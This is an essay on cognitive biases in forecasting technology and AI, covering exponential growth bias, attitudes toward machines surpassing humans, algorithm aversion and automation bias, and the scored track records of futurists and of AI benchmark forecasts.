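The way a series is presented affects how accurately people judge it. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a falling series instead of a rising one. With the falling series, about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers got the right answer. An analyst who wanted managers to take a trend seriously might therefore tell them that the cost of a task halves every four months, rather than that the number of tasks per pound doubles.

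The bias also appears outside odd-looking laboratory series. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that they were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line but had trouble when it curved. Econlib (2009), an economics blog, quotes a study of economic growth in which the right answer was an increase of 238.64 per cent, the result of 5 per cent annual growth over 25 years. Around nine in ten participants guessed too low and only 10 to 15 per cent came close, though experts underestimated less.

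Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner looked for the same bias in beliefs about AI in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). The University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes two experiments in which several hundred Americans answered questions about AI and humans some decades from now. Meikle and Bonner concluded that people tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do because they underestimate exponential growth. This finding is more directly relevant to the expectation of continuity than those about bonds or pollution. But those decades haven't happened yet, so the answers are underestimates only if the growth continues and capability grows with it.

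(In the university's article Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times, which he values at "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much. These numbers really are hard to get a feel for.)

Underestimating exponential growth leads to a wrong forecast when the growth is exponential, but it may not when the growth levels off. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) points out that most or all of the processes people model as exponential eventually run into limits, so a curve that levels off may be a better guide to the long run. The last column of the table follows such a curve. Four months ago it stood at 0.53, compared with 0.5 for the quantity that keeps doubling, and with noisy data nobody could tell the two apart. Yet after two years it has reached only 7.2. Someone who naively expected 4 is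 then much closer than someone who understood exponential growth and expected 64.

Growth bias also can't explain much of the disagreement among specialists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Two economists could forecast the same AI progress and still disagree about whether people will be making the investment decisions after it.

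Some groups also seem able to avoid the error. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, examined a survey's forecasts for five tests related to AI research and found that the median forecast was mostly right. But half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, so they were not typical of the public. Their forecasts were also for the end of the year, which leaves much less time for errors to compound than a pension plan does.

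### Not wanting to be overtaken

When Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection in 1950, he thought people liked to believe that humans were necessarily superior to the rest of creation, because then they couldn't lose their commanding position. He guessed that intellectuals would be especially prone to this belief, since they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their case for human superiority on it. He said that people who made the objection needed consolation rather than a refutation. He had no data to support these ideas, and nobody else had any for a long time afterward.

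Meikle and Bonner also found that participants rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves, which is relevant to Turing's suspicion. Meikle's explanation is that we are motivated to believe what we want to happen, and that most of us don't want AI to be smarter than humans. He compares it with underestimating one's own risk of cancer.

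This may be right, but a participant could accept the growth and reject the conclusion without wishful thinking. She might agree that computers will become a thousand times faster but doubt that speed is what makes a good judge or chief executive. An experimenter could learn more by asking the same people about a welcome consequence of equally rapid progress, such as a cure for a disease. If they accepted that but rejected the unwelcome consequence on the same evidence, wishful thinking would be the natural explanation.

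Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin examined a subtler reaction in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into ones that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and ones that people consider distinctively human, such as humour, personality and having beliefs. Some participants then read an article about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than the other participants did. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

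In their account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin add that participants who read about AI thought no less of the attributes humans share with it, such as logic, than before. This makes their reaction less defensive than it first appears, because people who wanted to set humans apart from machines would presumably have said that logic never mattered much. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether regular users still react the same way.

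The studies are not direct evidence about forecasts, since a person could rate humour as essential to being human and still expect software to be running the Treasury in ten years. But the reaction could keep people expecting humans to remain the main decision-makers despite evidence to the contrary. Suppose a manager believes that people will always make the decisions that matter. When software takes over pricing, she decides that pricing was only calculation, and that the decisions that matter are the ones requiring empathy. When software takes over hiring, she redefines them again. She never has to give up her forecast because she keeps changing which decisions it covers. Santoro and Monin did not test whether people do this over time, though it would be well worth testing.

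Art was one of the activities that people expected machines not to take up. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 participants saw artworks labelled as made by a human or by an AI. People liked the same work less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative, which is some evidence that the label threatened a belief they cared about.

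Preferring paintings by humans is also a matter of what someone values, and is no more an error than preferring an original Vermeer to a perfect copy. The preference could even help human painters stay in business. Someone who holds it would make a forecasting error only if she assumed that everyone else shared it, or that it also applied to invoices and freight schedules, where hardly anybody cares who did the work.

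*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts that an interviewer asked the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1989 whether a computer would one day be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He explained that intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996 he won a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, but its pawn sacrifice in the first game astonished him because it seemed so human. He concluded that he had a few years left, but he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

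The website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this error *mechanomorphism*. It is the assumption that a machine can only work mechanically, and therefore can't do anything for which people need intuition. Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns, but it found the sacrifice by searching through an enormous number of positions. Kasparov may have been right about how humans play good chess, but he assumed there was no other way to play it.

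Kasparov might also have answered as he did out of pride, or because no machine had come close to beating him by then. We can't tell from one famous mistake which of these explanations is right, or how common such mistakes are. He also deserves credit for changing his mind considerably after a single game.

Yudkowsky has suggested another reason people may underestimate how far machines could surpass them. We tend to picture intelligence as a scale running from a dull person to Einstein. On a scale that includes mice and all possible machines, the two would be close together, and there might be a great deal of room above Einstein. Someone who thinks of the human range as the whole scale will expect a machine that has just matched a dull person to need a long time to match a brilliant one, but on Yudkowsky's scale it could do so quickly.

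This argument is about how people imagine intelligence, and it is worth considering even without an experiment. But it assumes that a single scale describes machines reasonably well. A program can be far better than Einstein at multiplication and worse than a five-year-old at tidying a bedroom, and it is unclear where on the scale such a program belongs. Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, that doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a machine that has it.

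### Trusting software too little and too much

People might expect humans to keep making decisions because they wouldn't trust software to do it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called *algorithm aversion*. Participants could earn money by relying on either an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

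Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants followed advice on numerical estimates more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two results are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see one make a mistake.

Recent experiments support something like this. The programme for the European Association of Social Psychology's conference *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises six studies by Roy Schulman, Yochanan Bigman and Melissa Ferguson, with 2,744 participants in all. People expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's, so they took a change in performance more seriously when it came from an AI. They may put a person's bad day down to tiredness, but they assume that a program that does badly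 is a bad program. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants that human and AI performance varied equally.

This applied to improvements as well as declines, which is a problem for the idea of a continuity bias. If people revise their opinion of AI faster than their opinion of humans, watching AI improve should shift their expectations quite quickly. People might learn readily from performance they see for themselves but ignore experts' predictions. That would fit the weak response to Menon and Zhang's texts, since participants read forecasts but did not see a machine perform.

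In another study in the same programme, Paul Conway asked 402 people about a scientist who delegated parts of a research project to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants expected the work to be less accurate and of lower quality if the model had done it, by about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. They also thought it less moral to delegate to the model, by almost as much. Their expectation about the quality of the work is closer to a forecast than most of what these researchers measured. Whether it was right depends on the model, the student and the project.

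In practice, people sometimes trust software too little and sometimes too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reviews studies in which shop managers and doctors resisted good advice from software. It also reviews studies of *automation bias*, or excessive reliance on automated advice. In one, incorrect AI output led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster. They worked 19 per cent more slowly with the tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

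The programmers tested tools that are now out of date, so the 19 per cent is mostly of historical interest. Their misjudgement is still instructive because they were skilled people estimating their own work on the same day. They were too optimistic about AI, which a general tendency to underrate machines would not explain.

Because of automation bias, people could also go on expecting humans to remain the main decision-makers long after this has stopped being true. A doctor who approves whatever the software proposes never decided to hand over her judgement, and because she still signs every form, nothing in her daily work shows her that the software is effectively making the decisions.

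### Reading human motives into machines

Some habits of thought make people too ready to expect machines to take over. One is *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human. If Anyone Builds It warns against arguments that AI systems will resent their unpaid work and turn on us, because a system can be highly capable without anything like resentment. The site compares these arguments to the covers of old pulp magazines, on which bug-eyed aliens carry off beautiful women. The illustrators knew what men found attractive and did not consider whether an insect would share their taste. Similarly, a person who knows what an ambitious politician would do with a superhuman intellect may assume that a machine would do the same. The site rejects the resentment argument even though it also expects AI to be dangerous, for other reasons.

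People can treat software as if it had human feelings without believing that it does. In three experiments that also appear in the EASP programme, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked what people want when they punish an AI. Participants who considered this in the abstract tended to want to punish the AI's creators. But participants who had just played a game with an AI that wronged them took tokens away from it rather than choosing options that would have reformed or deterred it, even though they knew the AI would never find out. If people respond this way to a program in a token game, they could easily suspect a more capable one of wanting to rule.

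The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, thinks that two biases may lead people to overestimate the chance of a single AI rapidly improving itself and seizing control. Humans evolved in small, fairly equal groups that had to watch for bullies, so we may be quick to suspect that some individual is about to take over. Western readers also learn history as a series of great men and heroic inventors, though most innovation comes from many people making small improvements. The idea of one brilliant machine outwitting the world fits both biases. Vinding has no experiment showing that either bias affects forecasts, and he says they justify somewhat more scepticism about the scenario but not dismissing it.

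A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. In an experiment that Roy-Stang and Davies describe, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like a feminist, then ranked statements about her by likelihood. Eighty-five per cent thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a later replication, 58 per cent made the mistake. People can make the same error with a forecast that a particular company will build a superhuman AI in 2031, lose control of it and watch it take over the banks, because each added detail makes the story more vivid and less likely.

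The marble experiment suggests that people underestimate the chance of losing control by one route or another, and the Linda experiment suggests that they overestimate the chance of losing it by any single route described in detail. The same person could make both mistakes, fearing a robot uprising too much because they have seen one in a film, and thinking too little about all the duller ways machines could end up making the decisions.

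Anthropomorphism can even strengthen the expectation that humans will remain the main decision-makers. Someone who pictures the end of human control as a coup will look for ambition in the machines. She will find none in her company's purchasing software, and she may reasonably feel reassured about coups. But the software can still end up choosing the suppliers if managers find its choices good enough to stop checking them.

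## Have forecasts about technology usually been too conservative?

If people tend to underestimate change, old forecasts about technology should have been too conservative more often than too bold. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was sure they had been. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he collected statements by scientists who had called something impossible, often shortly before somebody did it, and sorted their mistakes into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a *failure of imagination*, she reasons correctly from the known facts, but the decisive fact is still undiscovered and she doesn't allow for that possibility.

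Clarke's example of the second kind was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemistry of the heavenly bodies. Comte died in 1857, and about two years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found how to identify elements from the light they give off. Comte could hardly have foreseen this, though he could have written "by no method we have" instead of "never". Forecasters who lack nerve could have done better with the evidence they had, but when a crucial fact is missing, they can only leave some room for surprises.

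### Checking the famous cases

Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, the leading American astronomer of his day. Newcomb thought it was all but proven that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make "a practical machine by which man shall fly long distances through the air". On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he asked in the Independent, an American weekly, whether people might eventually have to give up on flight.

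Newcomb ruled out less than people remember. The word "known" left room for new discoveries (he mentioned neutralising gravity), and "long distances" left room for short hops. The longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, so it did not strictly refute him, but the Wrights' 24-mile flight in October 1905 did. Clarke calls Newcomb's mistake a failure of nerve, which means refusing to accept the conclusion that the facts you know point to. That label is odd, because Clarke himself says that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics.

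A New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", put the wait for a working aeroplane at between one million and ten million years. The figure came from a facetious comparison with birds evolving wings, in a piece making fun of Samuel Langley, whose government-funded machine had fallen into the Potomac two days before. The editorial was wrong about flight, but its figure was not a serious forecast, although people usually quote it as one.

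Another astronomer, William Pickering, made a more instructive mistake a few years after the first flights. He reasoned that the power an aircraft needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour would take 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 times as much, or about 470 horsepower, which he thought hopeless with the devices of the time. His arithmetic was right, but the rule holds only for an aircraft of the same shape in air of the same density, and designers changed both. By Pickering's rule, flying at 360 miles an hour would take almost 22,000 horsepower, but an early Spitfire reached that speed with roughly 1,000.

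The clearest example of failure of nerve in Clarke's collection is probably a 1926 paper by A. W. Bickerton on shooting a projectile at the moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram would need 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, but that a gram of nitroglycerine yields fewer than 1,500, and he called the proposal "basically impossible". Clarke pointed out that these figures only mean using at least ten grams of explosive for every gram of payload.

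The exact wording of the spaceflight quotations matters too. Richard Woolley, the incoming Astronomer Royal, became notorious for calling space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik. In the fuller version that Time magazine printed, he added that nobody would ever put up enough money for it. That was also wrong, but it was a forecast about government funding rather than rocket technology.

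The physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the report in The Times. He had been discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that this method used more energy on average than it released. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic power more seriously in private, and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it.

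The newspaper report irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to London, and he soon thought of a way round the problem. If the atoms of some element each released two neutrons after absorbing one, the reaction could keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and experimented with several that did not. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago that included Szilard started the first chain reaction in December 1942.

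Clarke classed Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination and claimed that no scientist could have predicted the nuclear reactor before the discovery of fission. Szilard came close in 1933, when the decisive fact was still unknown but a physicist could already describe what it would have to be. The boundary between Clarke's two kinds of failure is therefore less sharp than he made it.

Some of the most popular quotations of overly cautious forecasts seem to be made up. Nobody has found evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that the world would need about five computers. His son did tell shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected five orders for a particular machine and got eighteen. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office, supposedly announced in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented, but he wrote enthusiastically about invention in his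 report for that year. Nobody has found the original of a memo in which Western Union's managers supposedly dismissed the telephone.

### Why a list of wrong predictions proves little

Even a list of genuine quotations can't show that forecasts are usually too conservative, because the compiler picked each one for being wrong in that direction. Few people collect correct forecasts, such as statements that a perpetual motion machine won't work. If scientists called a thousand things impossible and were right about 950 of them, the other fifty would still fill a book, and its readers might conclude that scientists are bad at judging what is impossible.

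Many forecasts about technology have also been too optimistic. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. American planners in the 1960s expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic airliners, but airlines flew only fourteen Concordes and retired the last in 2003.

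Clarke knew that people had also expected things that never came. *Welcome to the Future* reproduces his list of anticipated inventions, which includes telephones, submarines and robots, but also invisibility, teleportation and communication with the dead. Still, he concluded that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough. This is hard to disprove, because if something possible never happens, one can always say that people didn't want it enough.

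### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

A better test is to count how many forecasts in a whole collection came true, including the dull ones. In 1963 Michael Crichton, a student who later became a novelist, reviewed Clarke's book and wrote that most recent predictions looked "unaccountably timid" in retrospect (The Harvard Crimson's *The Shape of the Future*). Four years later Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*. Kahn's biographer called it "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. The book listed one hundred innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century, and these forecasts were not timid.

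Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the forecasts for the hundred innovations described as "very likely". The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The share was about 80 per cent for computers and communications, and below half in every other field. If "very likely" meant a probability of 90 per cent, around ninety of the innovations should have arrived.

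The economist John Kay points out that we don't light cities with artificial moons, mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies, as some forecasters predicted. He thinks someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. The underestimate of electronics fits the panel's verdict on computers, because a forecaster can correctly say that a device will exist by 2000 and still have no idea how good or cheap it will be.

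But a score like this can mislead in the opposite direction from Clarke's collection. The hundred items were all things that Kahn and Wiener expected to happen, so the panel could count the predictions that failed but not the inventions they never thought of.

Forecasters of military technology seem to have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed predictions from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020, from unmanned systems to guns and missiles, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Kott and Perconti's 2025 summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put it at 76 per cent or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and the rest, so the overall figure may not describe either group well.

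Military forecasters have some advantages. Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a major weapon commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Someone in the 1990s making a forecast for 2020 could therefore have been looking at technology already under development. Armies can also make a forecast come true by ordering the weapon, but predictions of undersea colonies for the public had no such buyer.

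Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that these retrospective studies share many limitations, and favors experiments in which forecasts are recorded now and checked after at least ten years. Old forecasts rarely come with probabilities or precise wording, so their scores depend heavily on the judgment of the person marking them.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The table leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses,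 and its middle column is his totals minus his technology scores.

| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about its interaction with the economy or culture | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |

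A score near 50 per cent is better than random guessing would achieve, because most of these predictions picked out one possibility among many. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 he could imagine fusion-powered factories extracting metals from seawater before the century ended. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be too exciting, although Clarke had warned firmly against failures of nerve. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up the three writers as not great, but not terrible.

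The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. He chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and marked their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent, on a list that a business partner had cited as evidence of 86 per cent accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and the business author Patrick Dixon had the highest score, 10 per cent.

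Part of the difference comes from how the forecasts were marked. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, while Karnofsky drops near misses along with the ambiguous cases. Counting everything Karnofsky dropped as a miss would lower Asimov from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke from 47 to 40 and Heinlein from 32 to 28, so this explains only a little of the difference. Luu also refuses to mark a claim that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong, while Arb gave credit for some such claims. But Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists he marked, so much of the gap is probably real.

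Karnofsky and Luu also examined the same ratings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Karnofsky counted the individual votes and found that "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one. He called Kurzweil's wider record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the votes for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 came out as "true", while 32 came out as "false". Luu's method seems better for judging how many predictions came true, because the volunteers could choose which ones to rate. By either method, Kurzweil predicted more change by 2019 than occurred.

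In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil's error was the opposite of exponential growth bias, because he predicted accelerating growth from a nearly linear trend.

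The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's comparison. He had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected dramatic changes. He had some luck, as with his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left on 31 January of that year. His method is good for showing that other people are too excited, but it would almost never have led anyone to predict a large change early.

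Clarke thought that too much knowledge could clog the imagination, and that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Luu found that people who forecast well, such as Microsoft's leaders writing about the internet in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail. Newcomb's case supports Luu's view more than Clarke's, because Newcomb was an expert on planets, not on flight. Still, expertise doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

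### The price of solar power

Forecasts of a quantity are a fairer test than lists of inventions, because they can be wrong in either direction. The clearest measured case of conservatism is in forecasts of the cost of solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from the large computer models that researchers use to study climate policy. The average projection was for the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6 per cent a year from 2010 to 2020, and none was for a fall of as much as 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

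If the cost falls by 2.6 per cent a year, after ten years it will be 0.974 to the power of ten, or about 77 per cent, of its starting level.

| Yearly fall in cost | Share of the 2010 cost left in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% |
| 10% (roughly the earlier trend for panels) | 35% |
| 15% (what happened) | 20% |

A system that cost £1,000 in 2010 would have cost about £770 on the average projection, but actually cost about £200. This was mostly a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense, since panels had been getting cheaper by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades and forecasters could have extended that trend. Many modellers instead assumed a minimum cost, and the real price fell below it.

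Solar power is a famous example because forecasts missed by so much, so it has some of the same weakness as Clarke's quotations. A modeller who expected nuclear power stations to keep getting cheaper in the 1970s would have been too optimistic. Albright suggests looking for trends that sustain themselves, where falling costs let more people use a technology and improve it, which lowers the costs again. Solar panels and computer chips both fit this pattern because they are small products that factories make in enormous numbers. Faster travel doesn't, because the power needed rises steeply with speed, as Pickering calculated, and airliners now fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

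Overall, the record doesn't support the claim that forecasts about technology are usually too conservative. Forecasters have tended to underestimate electronics and solar power, and to overestimate transport, new materials, medicine and settlements in unlikely places. They have made both mistakes about spaceflight. Scientists mocked it until Sputnik, but in 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010, with ships that could carry several hundred million people a year.

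### Forecasting a device and forecasting who controls it

All three novelists in Arb's study predicted technology's interaction with the economy or culture less accurately than they predicted what it could do. The study covers few predictions, especially for Asimov, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. But there is good reason to expect such a gap. Physics and engineering determine whether a machine can exist, but its effects also depend on what people want and what the law allows. Mack points out in *Is specific technological progress predictable?* that different societies can use the same technology in different ways.

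The economist Nathan Rosenberg writes in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* that even people who had an invention in front of them often misjudged what it was for. His examples include the radio and the laser. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores were feasible but that people did not want them.

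Forecasts about who makes decisions have gone wrong as well. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler predicted that the pace of change would end top-down command in companies and governments between 1995 and 2020. Luu writes that many companies are now more top-down than before, partly because technology lets employers watch their staff more closely. O'Neill thought most earlier futurists had made this type of mistake, overestimating social and political change while underestimating technology. If he was right, someone could correctly forecast very capable machines and still be too quick to conclude that people would lose control to them.

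Around 1950 Heinlein predicted that an electronic brain connected to a continent-wide radar net would control all aircraft. Arb first scored this as correct, apparently because of autopilots, and agreed to call it ambiguous after a reader objected, though the reader still thought it was wrong. Much of the equipment was later built, and in June 1965 a British Trident made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight. Software now does most of the flying, but human controllers still direct the traffic and the captain can switch the autopilot off. To predict that in 1950, an engineer would have needed to know about liability law and passengers' fears as well as the equipment.

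## Have forecasts about AI been too slow or too fast?

Researchers started forecasting AI almost as soon as they started building it, and many early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected that by then a computer would have proved an important new theorem and written music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

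Chess took about forty years instead of ten, with Deep Blue beating Kasparov in 1997. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important, but a reasonable candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996. Critics still disagree about computer music, and most psychologists have never written their theories as programs.

In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They couldn't by 1985, and they still can't. But he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and in services that depend on face-to-face contact, and this part of the forecast has been much more accurate.

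In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers told the magazine that fifteen years was more realistic. Both forecasts were too early. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but he had written in a 1967 book that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, which was also too early.

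Forecasts about driverless cars in the 2010s were also too fast. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither forecast was close, but both were partly advertising, because both men had something to sell. By early 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, but people still drove on nearly every car journey in the country.

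Driving is hard to automate partly because rare failures matter so much. A program that gets 99.9 per cent of exam questions right is excellent, but a car that makes twenty trips a day and completes 99.9 per cent of them without a serious mistake will still make one about every seven weeks.

People have also expected progress to be much slower than it was. In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan, as saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than nineteen years later, in March 2016. Hut was right about the method he knew, because Go has far too many possible positions for the kind of search Deep Blue used, but he did not allow for a program that could learn which moves looked promising. Even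 in 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top player would take about ten more years.

We remember these forecasts because they were badly wrong, so they have the same weakness as Clarke's collection of quotations. Forecasting contests, in which people commit to numbers in advance, are a better test.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 a research group led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict scores on four *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. One was MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, of which the best system at the time solved 6.9 per cent. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years and could win money for accuracy. Steinhardt described the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in*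 (2022).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Difficult mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many specialised subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Results on MATH and MMLU were above forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. Forecasters were too optimistic about the last benchmark, which measures how well a system withstands deliberate deception.

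The miss on MATH was so large partly by chance, because researchers published the 50.3 per cent result on the day the question closed. But the forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025, so even if the result had come out a day later, their forecasts for the following years would still have been too low. The prizes were also small, averaging about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt separately paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3 per cent even by 2026.

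Percentage points make it hard to see how large this error was. Scores usually rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100, so it helps to convert them to odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer. A score of 6.9 per cent equals odds of about 0.074. Doubling those odds gives a score of 12.9 per cent, almost exactly what the forecasters predicted for the next year. The actual score was 50.3 per cent, or odds of about one, which takes nearly four doublings. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a similar mistake in his own forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

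Some forecasters learned quickly. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of a forecast Steinhardt had made a year earlier, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also did well, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that superforecasters kept underestimating progress in the second year.

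### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, then tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

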